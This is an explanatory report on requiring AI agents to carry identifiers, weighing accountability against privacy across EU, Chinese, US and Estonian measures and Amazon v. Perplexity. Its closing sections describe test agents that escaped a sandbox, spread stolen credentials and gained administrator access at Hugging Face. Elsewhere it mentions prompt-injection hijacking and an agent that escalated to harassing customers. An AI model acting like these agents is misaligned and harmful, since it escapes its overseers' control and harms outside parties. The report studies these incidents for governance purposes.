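# Requiring AI agents to identify themselves, and what it costs in privacy

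## What an agent identifier is and what it is meant to do

An agent identifier is a label on an AI agent, or on the things the agent does, that lets other people recognise the agent or look up facts about it. Aircraft carry tail numbers for similar reasons. Governments, standards bodies and companies are now designing such labels, and some want to make them compulsory. They hope that when an agent causes damage, someone will be able to find out whose it was. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because an agent runs errands for a person and a record of those errands reveals much about that person.

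"AI agent" here means software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses much the same definition. The boundary is unclear, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents using a working test rather than a settled definition. The software had to be able to make at least three tool calls (a search, a click, a file edit) on its own from a high-level instruction, and to change things in the world as well as converse. A law on agents will need a similar test, or it will cover every chatbot.

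### Who is involved in one booking

Suppose a traveller rents a booking agent from a travel company and tells it to find a hotel room in Lisbon for under 120 euros a night. The traveller is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whom the law can hold responsible for it. The travel company is the operator, the party that deploys and runs the agent. It has no AI model of its own, so its software sends text to a model on another firm's servers, gets back a next step (open this page, fill in that form), carries it out, and repeats. That firm, the model vendor, logs each request against the travel company's account. A hotel's website receives the booking.

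One party often holds more than one of these roles. A company that runs an agent to book trips for its own staff is both operator and principal, and OpenAI is both vendor and operator of its ChatGPT Agent. As Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, an agent has no legal personhood, so responsibility has to be traced to a human or an organisation rather than to the software itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls identification that traces responsibility this way "thin", and uses "thick" for the harder project of holding AI systems themselves liable.

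Each party sees only its own part of the booking. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the vendor sees the model calls and the account behind them, but not what the agent does outside. The affected party sees the agent's actions but doesn't know the vendor or the account. If the agent mistakenly reserves forty rooms, the hotel has the reservations and a network address, the vendor has the text that led to them, and nobody has both. The evidence was split in the same way when an OpenAI agent broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026. In the travel example, the account with the vendor belongs to the travel company, so a trace through the vendor stops there, and only the travel company's own customer records can identify the traveller.

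### What the hotel can learn

People who talk about "identifying" an agent may mean any of four things, and the hotel learns something different from each.

| What comes with the booking request | What the hotel learns | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: "an AI agent is acting" | That software, not a person, is filling in the form | Which agent it is, and whose |
| Identification: "this is the travel company's booking agent" | Which product the sender claims to be | Proof, since a copycat can send the same words |
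| Authentication: the same label with a valid signature | That the request came from whoever holds the travel company's key | Who the traveller is |
| Naming the principal: the traveller's legal name | Whom to bill, report or sue | Proof, unless somebody has checked the name |

A rule that requires only the first row, such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, creates a disclosure duty. Such a duty affects the traveller's privacy little, but it also gives the hotel little information to use in an investigation.

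The rows are easy to conflate. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on the subject, defines an agent identifier as indicating "whether and which AI agents are involved", which covers the first two rows. It also suggests that a unique identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, which adds the last row. A drafter who borrows that definition may mandate far more than they intended.

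At the end of 2025, websites got very little identifying information from AI agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents in their index. Seven published stable network address ranges and user-agent strings (text that a browser or other program sends to state its type), so a site could check one against the other. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser, which made their traffic look like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The index relies on public documents, not tests of live traffic, so it would miss a disclosure that a company makes but doesn't document.

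Checking which agent is calling (authentication) is separate from checking what it is allowed to do (authorisation). Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is calling does very little to help a service decide whether to let it proceed. A service can also establish that an agent has the authority to do something without learning who granted that authority. When an agent books a room in Lisbon, the hotel mostly needs to know that somebody will pay, and a name is only one way of finding that out.

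### Signatures and certificates

Authentication, in the table's third row, relies on digital signatures. The travel company generates a pair of linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a booking request, its software usually computes a short, fixed-length digest of the request, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, a string of bits sent with the request. The hotel's software computes the digest again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the request on the way, even just the arrival date. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can create a signature that anyone can then verify.

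A valid signature doesn't by itself prove who signed a message, because anyone can make a key pair. NIST gives the example of a person who makes one, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The signature would still be valid. Certificates address this problem. A trusted party, the certification authority, checks who owns a public key and then signs a statement that ties the key to its owner. The hotel then has to trust the authority instead of each stranger's own claim about who they are. Browsers already rely on certificates when they open a secure connection to a website.

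A credential for an agent is the same device with a wider range of contents. It is a digitally signed statement about the agent, such as that it belongs to the travel company or that it acts for a verified person. The signature protects the statement from forgery, but the statement can still be false if the signer was careless. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker can also redirect the agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads, a trick known as prompt injection, and the agent's signatures will all remain valid.

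### Anonymity, pseudonymity and linkability

The privacy vocabulary comes largely from *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), the Internet Architecture Board's guidance for engineers. A person is anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out from a set of other people, called the "anonymity set". Anonymity therefore depends on who is observing. If the travel company's agent books without giving a name, the traveller is anonymous to the hotel among all of the company's customers, but not to the company itself. The traveller is much better hidden from the hotel if the company has a million customers than if it has twelve.

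A pseudonym is a name, such as "customer 7F3A", that someone uses in one setting and that does not reveal their other names. Linkability is how well an observer can tell that separate actions come from the same agent or person. A pseudonym with high linkability protects people much less than they usually expect. Cooper and colleagues warn that if someone presents the same certificate in every interaction, the recipients can put together everything that person did over time. If one of those records includes the person's name, it identifies them in all the others. Suppose the traveller's agent shows the same label to the hotel, a clinic and a job board, and the clinic knows the traveller's name. If the three share their logs, the hotel and the job board learn the name too.

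Pseudonyms protect privacy better when people use each one in fewer places and replace it more often. One compromise is a pairwise pseudonym, which stays the same within one service but differs between services. It lets a hotel recognise a returning agent, but the hotel cannot use it to match its records with a clinic's or to warn the clinic about an agent that behaved badly.

### The argument for identifiers

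*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for giving AI systems IDs. Each ID has two parts: an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any facts that someone dealing with the agent might want, such as safety test results or a list of past incidents. The ID is attached to a single running instance, roughly one chat session. The paper compares it to a tail number that links an aircraft to its maintenance history, a certificate that verifies a website's identity, and a serial number that makes a product recall possible. The argument is based mainly on three uses.

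One use of an agent ID is to investigate incidents. For example, a user might set an agent to run phone scams, and that agent might start several sub-agents through different companies. If the phone company requires an ID before it connects a call and stores that ID with its call records, police can trace a victim's complaint to the sub-agent, then to its parent agent, and then, probably with a warrant for the operator's logs, to the user. Chan and colleagues are cautious about this benefit. Police could already ask internet providers to trace network addresses, so on a conservative reading the ID only saves time. Chocron and colleagues similarly argue that existing methods work for single incidents but fail when there are many. Saving time matters a good deal if agents produce incidents by the thousand, but it is a more modest benefit than talk of untraceable agents suggests.

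Agent identifiers could also help penalise repeat offenders. Suppose an agent malfunctions and floods one discussion forum after another with spam. The first forum can revoke the access token it issued, but that doesn't keep the agent off the second. With a common ID, the operator would receive several complaints about the same agent and could shut it down, and other services could turn it away. The scheme depends on the ID being hard to shed. Chan and colleagues concede that users could lend their IDs, or copy the inputs of an old session into a new one to break the link between them. This hardly matters for careless operators, who have no wish to hide, but penalising a spammer requires an ID tied to something the spammer cannot replace in a minute, which favours the account or the principal. It also requires linkability across services, which pairwise pseudonyms remove.

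The remaining use of an ID is to check an agent's safety properties. Before sending private data to someone else's agent, a user may want to know that nobody has hijacked it. A trusted third party could inspect the agent's history for prompt injection and add a certification to the ID, but the inspector would see the whole history, as the paper acknowledges. The facts on an ID can also become outdated. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes a model's properties and testing.

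These cases are hypothetical, so Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation", mainly where agents move money or contact people. They say services could slow down agents without IDs but should still let them in.

### The privacy worry in the same paper

An identifier by itself reveals nothing about the user, but Chan and colleagues warn that the information linked to it can. Timestamps and incident reports can reveal who the user is, and once an identifier exists, there will be pressure to attach more information to it. If the operator keeps a database matching IDs to user accounts, hackers could steal it, or an overreaching government could force the operator to open it. Even without that database, services can record which IDs they encounter, much as cookies are used to track people across sites. An attacker's agent could also send spam under somebody else's ID, and an innocent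 user may be blamed, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

Their last worry is that agents with IDs may come to deal mainly with one another, which would put people whose agents have none at a severe disadvantage. This worry is the most relevant to compulsion, because people would then have little real choice about using IDs, even under a voluntary scheme.

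Agent identification may be worse for privacy than cookies. A browsing history shows that a person visited some airline websites. In Flanagan's example, an agent's instructions could show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and arrives in time for a job interview that their employer does not know about. Flanagan argues that a service can recognise software as an agent without identifying its user, but that the information services exchange to trust the agent may well identify the user.

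### How mature the schemes are

In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that the proposed frameworks for agent identity were in early development, and that it was too soon to say whether any would be effective or practical at scale. Cost, compatibility with existing systems and resistance to tampering were all unresolved.

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public what information an agent's identity should contain. Their first project excluded external agents from untrusted sources, which is what a traveller's agent would be to a hotel. That April, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and found no single standard that covers an agent's identity over its whole life. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has already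 called for a central platform to register agents.

### The decisions a rule-maker faces

Anyone who writes a rule has to start from what the law already demands of agents, and then settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Which harms should the identifier deter? A careless operator and a professional fraudster respond to different things.
2. What does the identifier name (a product, an operator, a single session), and how does a recipient check it?
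3. Who may vouch for an agent, and what keeps the voucher honest?
4. What does the mark record, and do the people who carry it know that it is there?
5. Can an agent prove that a responsible principal stands behind it without naming that principal?
6. Who may trace the label to a person, and on what conditions?
7. How should services treat an agent that carries no credential?
8. What happens to people who have good reason to stay anonymous?
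9. Would a way to trace one harmful agent after the fact do enough of the work that nobody needs to label all the others?

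## What laws and bills now demand of agents

Most of the rules on agent identity that governments announced in 2026 do not yet bind anyone. The useful facts about each are who must comply, what they must reveal and to whom, whether the rule is binding, and what the penalty is. The European Union comes first because it already has a binding duty in force, though a narrow one.

### The EU's duty to disclose AI

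Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. A provider is roughly the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. For breaches, Article 99 allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

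The European Commission issued its official interpretation, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty took effect. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines are non-binding, but the Commission means them to shape how national authorities enforce Article 50. The Commission counts agents among the systems covered. In a Commission press release (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen spoke of systems that interact with people "such as chatbots and AI agents". The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's examples include chatbot agents and bots on social networks. Its *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) also says that Article 50 would determine how agents identify themselves.

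The first paragraph of Article 50 requires less than the phrase "identify themselves" suggests. Suppose the traveller's agent telephones the hotel in Lisbon. The receptionist must be able to tell that the caller is an AI system, but has no right under Article 50 to know anything else. If the agent makes the same booking through the form on the hotel's website, it deals only with a server. There is no person to inform, so the first paragraph seems to require nothing.

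The second paragraph of Article 50 might fill this gap. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that an agent's actions plausibly count as outputs too. On this reading, the article likely requires labels on web requests, such as online payments, and on actions in a browser. GovAI adds that metadata makes such labels feasible, and that they would serve the article's purpose because people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for human opinion. The article also requires marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". GovAI infers from this that anyone should be able to verify who created a label, for example a particular developer, and whether somebody has tampered with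 it.

The argument from purpose is good for social media but weaker for a hotel booking, which nobody would mistake for an opinion. The argument from the text is more doubtful, because the paragraph lists four kinds of content, and a click or a payment is not obviously any of them. GovAI published its analysis before the final guidelines and says only that the article "likely" requires such labels. It proposed wording for the voluntary code of practice that accompanies Article 50, so companies would at least have a clear way to comply. It concedes that labels could fail to inform anyone if most online content comes from AI or if people ignore them. Even if GovAI is right, the label would lead back to a developer, not to the traveller.

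### China's guidance and its planned identity codes

China has gone further in designing identifiers for agents, but little of what it has published is compulsory. Three agencies published a joint policy document on 8 May 2026, called the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The agencies were the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission). The official English-language report, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), uses the word "guidelines" throughout. The Opinions are meant to spread agents as much as to control them. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official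 gave the risks behind the document as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour, but also cited a government target for new AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% adoption by 2027.

Item 4, on registration, reads "Explore the creation of agent registration platforms" in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. These platforms would manage digital identities, let people search for agents, and hold information on each agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certificates. Item 7 also uses "explore", for blockchain and similar technology that could make agents' behaviour traceable in key applications. When Chinese agencies undertake to explore something, companies do not yet have to do it. The Singapore Consensus therefore made the proposal sound firmer than it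 is when it reported that the regulator had called for a central registration platform.

Filing (notifying a regulator of a product) is covered separately, in item 11. For "sensitive sectors and key industries", the internet regulator and the sector's own regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For everyday entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Item 11 doesn't list the sensitive sectors, give a start date or set a fine. A company that builds a medical or financial agent can expect a filing duty, but it will come from whatever rule the company's regulator writes under item 11. A hotel-booking agent probably belongs in the lighter tier.

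The other Chinese instrument is a set of seven technical documents on how agents connect to one another, published in June 2026 as GB/Z 185-2026. The prefix GB/Z marks guiding technical documents, whereas GB marks mandatory national standards and GB/T recommended ones. SESEC's briefing for European companies, *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, also describes the seven as guiding technical documents. Ma's Chinese press report, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, does too, although it counts eight.

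The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how the identity system would work:

1. Someone submits an agent to an identity registration service provider, which verifies it.
2. The provider opens an account for the agent, allocates an identity code and issues credentials. Each code belongs to one agent only.
3. Before two agents interact, each authenticates the other, and the credentials help to determine what each may do.
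4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

The ministry's statement that agents "shall" authenticate each other applies only to companies that choose to follow its guiding document. However, SESEC reports that the Standardization Administration of China plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after it has recruited pilot organisations and gathered enough feedback. All agents operating in China might then need a code. This is the most important development for a foreign company to watch, but SESEC gives no date for it.

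Secondary accounts have blurred these distinctions. Lu (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, calls the seven documents "national standards" and says they bring unified identity authentication and tracing throughout. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, citing state television, describes a unified identity framework "for all AI agents". That is the goal, but a reader could easily take it for a requirement. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists agents among three regulatory developments that China introduced in July 2026, but the Opinions date from May. In July, the industry ministry published its explanation of the standards, and a cybersecurity standards committee opened a consultation on a draft guide to secure interaction between agents. The consultation closed on 12 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Network Security Standard Practice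 Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*, 2026). None of this created a general filing duty in force from July.

A centre for agent identity began trial operation in Xiamen on 18 September 2026, the second such centre after Beijing's, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). It registers identifiers, verifies identities, and helps agents find one another and work together across systems. Li Bingqi, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said the network is needed because agents now handle business for people, so others need to know who an agent is, whom it represents, what it can do and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Li said the network is also meant to strengthen China's ability to set the rules for a new kind of internet. Companies would benefit because they would not have to authenticate each new partner from scratch.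 Six applications joined the demonstration network at the launch, and the first to put it to real use traces the origin of goods in trade among the BRICS countries.

### A registry in exchange for access: the US bill

The main proposal in the United States, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would make registration a condition of a new right. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it is pending before the Senate's commerce committee. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) quotes Warner as saying that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve". The bill would therefore protect the person who uses an agent at least as much as the website it visits.

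According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a user could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change account settings on a large online platform, on the same terms as the user. The platform would have to offer such agents an interface on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, and could not simply shut out its competitors' agents. In return, the company that provides the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using the interface, and certify that it meets its duties to follow the user's instructions, avoid self-dealing, protect the user's data and keep auditable records in real time. It could not use the data for advertising or behavioural profiling.

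The FTC would learn who the agent's provider is. The platform could verify who the agent is, whether it is registered and what the user has authorised it to do, through protocols that NIST would select or write. The user would get the record of the agent's actions, at least under the June discussion draft that DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) summarises. The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and would treat violations as breaches of an FTC rule, with civil penalties that could apply per user. Platforms could refuse or revoke an agent's access for security reasons, but would have to report each refusal to the FTC.

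The June draft of the bill covered only platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers in any of the previous 12 months, which would include the largest retailers and exclude the hotel in Lisbon. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and act as the user. It is written as if agents will connect through a separate channel. It also does not settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected.

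Warner cited the recent attack on Hugging Face when presenting the bill, but an FTC register of providers would not have stopped it. OpenAI's agents had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, and the research group METR found that about 700 of them carried out the attack. They got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, not by requesting access on a consumer's behalf. The register was also not needed to identify the provider, because OpenAI reported within days that the agents were its own. The bill's requirements for security safeguards and auditable records are more relevant to such an incident than its registry is.

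### Estonia's plan for agent ID numbers

Estonia has a different reason for identifying agents, which is to limit what they can do. At present an agent usually logs in as its user and can reach everything the user can. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced a plan to give AI assistants their own personal identification numbers, saying, "Agents must have limited, controllable, and auditable authorizations" (Stan 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). An agent with its own number could, for instance, have permission to book a doctor's appointment but not to sign contracts.

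Estonia's plan aims mainly to reduce how much power a person must give an agent. This could improve privacy, because the agent would see less of the person's data, but the plan would also make the agent's actions easier to trace. Estonia's 1.3 million residents already use digital IDs to see a doctor, sign documents and even marry, so the state could attach the new agent numbers to a working system. The announcement did not require anyone to obtain a number or set a penalty for not having one. Anyone drafting a similar law will have to decide whether an agent may still act under its user's own login, because allowing this would make the number effectively optional.

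### Amazon's terms and the Perplexity case

Even without legislation, large websites can require agents to identify themselves as a condition of access, and Amazon has tried to enforce such a condition in court. It sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a shopper tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the shopper's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

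In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals said "the core of the dispute" was Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string announcing that an agent, the Assistant in its Comet browser, was active. Perplexity had an obvious reason to omit the string, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first detected and blocked the Assistant.

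Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, which helped the company show the financial loss that the federal law requires. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit paused the order during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

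The appeals court's reasoning depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, which excludes the Assistant itself. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, access means entering a computer system. The browser on the shopper's own machine contacted Amazon's computers, and Perplexity's servers never did, so the judges concluded that the shopper accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Because the law is mainly criminal, they also resolved any ambiguity against liability. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping an agent to enter.

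The court held only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two hacking laws on these facts. It did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself or whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that the ruling concerns agents that run on a shopper's own machine. The result could well be different for an agent that runs on its operator's servers and contacts Amazon from there.

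The current state of the suit follows from that footnote. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another bid by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

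Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already denied that Muse can see passwords. According to Constantin, Amazon says that agents that buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

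That sentence contains two demands, and a rule-maker should separate them. An agent can operate openly and still be allowed in. But if agents that identify themselves are usually blocked, operators will keep disguising them as ordinary browsers. The AI AGENT Act addresses this by giving registered agents a right to enter, but only if they use the separate interface, so as it stands it would not settle the argument over Comet.

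### Sorting the duties

Besides disclosure duties such as Article 50, the laws and bills contain two other kinds of requirement. A registration duty requires someone to enter an agent or its provider on a list, and a condition of access lets a particular service turn away agents that do not comply.

| Instrument | Kind of duty | Who carries it | What they reveal, and to whom | Force and penalty |
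|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure | Provider | That AI is acting, to the person dealing with it | Law in force; fines |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Registration, in sensitive sectors | Companies that the sector regulators choose | A filing, to regulators | Guidance; any penalty depends on later rules |
| GB/Z 185-2026 | Registration | Whoever registers the agent | A unique code and credentials, to the registration provider and other agents | Guidance; identity codes may become mandatory |
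| AI AGENT Act | Registration and condition of access | Agent providers, with matching duties on large platforms | The provider to the FTC; the agent's identity and permissions to the platform | Bill in committee; deregistration and civil penalties |
| Estonia's ID numbers | Registration, if it becomes a duty | Not settled | The agent's number and permissions, to the services it uses | Plan; no penalty announced |
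| Amazon's terms | Condition of access | Amazon's customers and, Amazon argues, agent companies | That an agent is shopping, to Amazon | Contract; blocking and lawsuits |

None of these measures requires every agent to be traceable to a person. China's identity codes would come closest if they became mandatory, since each agent would then have a unique code and an account with a registration provider. The AI AGENT Act would let investigators trace an agent to its provider and then to a user, but only for agents that enter large platforms through the official interface. Article 50 does not require tracing. In the one dispute that has reached an appeals court, Amazon wants to know whether software is using a customer's account. It already has the customer's name, address and payment card, because the Assistant shops inside that account.

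## Deciding which harms an identifier could deter

Agents do both accidental and deliberate harm, and a compulsory identifier would affect the two differently. Before writing a mandate, rule-makers need some idea of who would behave better because of it and who would evade it.

### The deterrence calculation

The economics of crime supplies a formula. The prospect of punishment deters a wrongdoer when

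p × F > G

where G is the gain the wrongdoer expects, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that somebody both traces and punishes them. It helps to split p into t, the chance that investigators trace the act to a person, and c, the chance that punishment follows once they have. The condition is then t × c × F > G. An identifier can raise t, but it leaves the other terms alone.

In an invented example, one run of an agent scam brings in 2,000 euros, and the penalty would cost the scammer the equivalent of 50,000. Investigators trace 5% of such scams, and a fifth of the traced ones end in punishment. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.2 × 50,000, or 500 euros, so the scam pays. If identifiers raise the tracing rate to 60%, the expected penalty becomes 6,000 euros and the scam is no longer worth running. But if the scammer lives in a country that rarely prosecutes, and only 2% of traced scams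 end in punishment, the expected penalty with identifiers is 600 euros, so the scam would still pay even if the police knew who ran it.

The formula also leaves out evasion. If the first scammer can buy a borrowed or fake identifier for 50 euros, and it brings the tracing rate back down to 5%, he faces an expected penalty of 500 euros and can carry on. An identifier therefore raises a wrongdoer's costs by at most the price of evading it. For a drafter who wants to deter fraud, that price is probably the most important number in the calculation.

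Careless operators, by contrast, usually gain little from their carelessness, such as the afternoon saved by not capping the number of rooms an agent may book. A modest rise in the chance of being traced could therefore change their behaviour, and they have no reason to pay for evasion. Some don't know that anything is wrong with their agent. An identifier can't deter them, but it lets somebody ring them and ask them to switch the agent off, which may be worth more than deterrence.

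All this assumes that the law punishes people. *How to Count AIs* compares linking agents to humans with the identity checks that banks run on customers, and argues that such links will not be enough because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. It proposes penalising AI systems directly, for instance by taking away money or computing power that they need for their goals. No legal system does this yet, so for now an identifier can reduce harm only by getting operators to take more precautions or react faster.

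### Four groups of harmful agents

Chocron and colleagues divide harmful agents by whether the operator intended harm. For a mandate, it also matters whether someone else has taken over the agent, and whether its AI model runs on a vendor's servers or is one anyone can download and run on their own machines. These distinctions give four groups, and for each one a rule-maker can ask whether the identifier would be present, true and useful.

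| Group | Present? | True? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessly configured | Usually, if the operator obeys the law | Yes | Yes, it leads to someone who can stop the agent and pay for the damage |
| Hijacked by planted instructions | Usually | Yes, but it points to the operator, not the hijacker | For stopping the agent, not for finding the culprit |
| Run by a wrongdoer on a hosted model | Only where a service insists on it | Often not | Sometimes, if it leads to a real account |
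| Run by a wrongdoer on a downloaded model | Only where a service insists on it | Often not | Rarely, because no vendor holds any records |

The case for a mandate is strongest for harms caused by careless operators. Chocron and colleagues describe a company that tells its agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers. Another company's price-monitoring agent sends so many requests that it overwhelms someone else's service. Neither operator wants these outcomes, so a working contact address would solve most of the problem.

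Suppose instead that a prompt injection makes an agent copy private data to a stranger. The agent's identifier is genuine and leads to its operator, who is also a victim. The person who planted the instructions has no identifier, so a mandate gives them no new reason to stop. It could still do some good, because operators who expect complaints may protect their agents better, but it could also lead people to blame the wrong party.

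A wrongdoer who uses a hosted model leaves records with the vendor whether or not the agent carries an identifier. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. No spy would attach a true identifier to such an agent. The vendor's account records are more useful to investigators, who may be able to reach them without an identifier by planting a recognisable signal for the agent to read. With a downloaded model, there is no vendor account to find, and Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run on such models from their tracing method.

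### How the mix changes the result

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose agents cause 1,000 harmful incidents a year, and a mandate would prevent 40% of those caused by careless operators, because most of these operators would comply and many would take more care. Suppose it would also prevent 10% of hijackings, because some operators would protect their agents better, and 10% of incidents involving wrongdoers who use hosted models, because some of them are too lazy or unskilled to evade it. It would prevent none of the incidents that involve downloaded models.

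| Group | Share prevented | Mostly accidents: incidents | Mostly accidents: prevented | Mostly attacks: incidents | Mostly attacks: prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessly configured | 40% | 600 | 240 | 100 | 40 |
| Hijacked | 10% | 200 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrongdoer, hosted model | 10% | 150 | 15 | 400 | 40 |
| Wrongdoer, downloaded model | 0% | 50 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 275 | 1,000 | 90 |

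The same rule prevents three times as many incidents when most are accidents as when most are attacks. The estimate of 90 incidents prevented when most are attacks may also be too high. If the 40 wrongdoers who stop using hosted models because of the rule switch to downloaded ones instead of giving up, the rule prevents only 50 incidents.

The rule's benefit also depends on how much damage each kind of incident does. If each deliberate incident does ten times as much damage as an accident or a hijacking, the rule prevents about 15% of the damage in the mostly-accidents case, even though it prevents 27.5% of the incidents. In the mostly-attacks case, it prevents about 5% of the damage. The rule will therefore look more effective to a government that counts incidents than to one that counts losses.

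The real split is hard to learn from what organisations publish. A vendor sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's misuse data and thinks they probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Security agencies count attacks but leave out incidents such as runaway booking agents. Victims often can't tell which group an incident belongs to, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

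### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models ran as agents inside a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could read them. On 11 July, agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

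Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own servers, using language models to separate serious alerts from routine ones. Its staff shut the intruder out, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, but not whose system it was. It guessed that the attacker had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used an unrestricted downloaded one. Both guesses were wrong. The attack came from a vendor that was testing its own models with the safeguards turned down.

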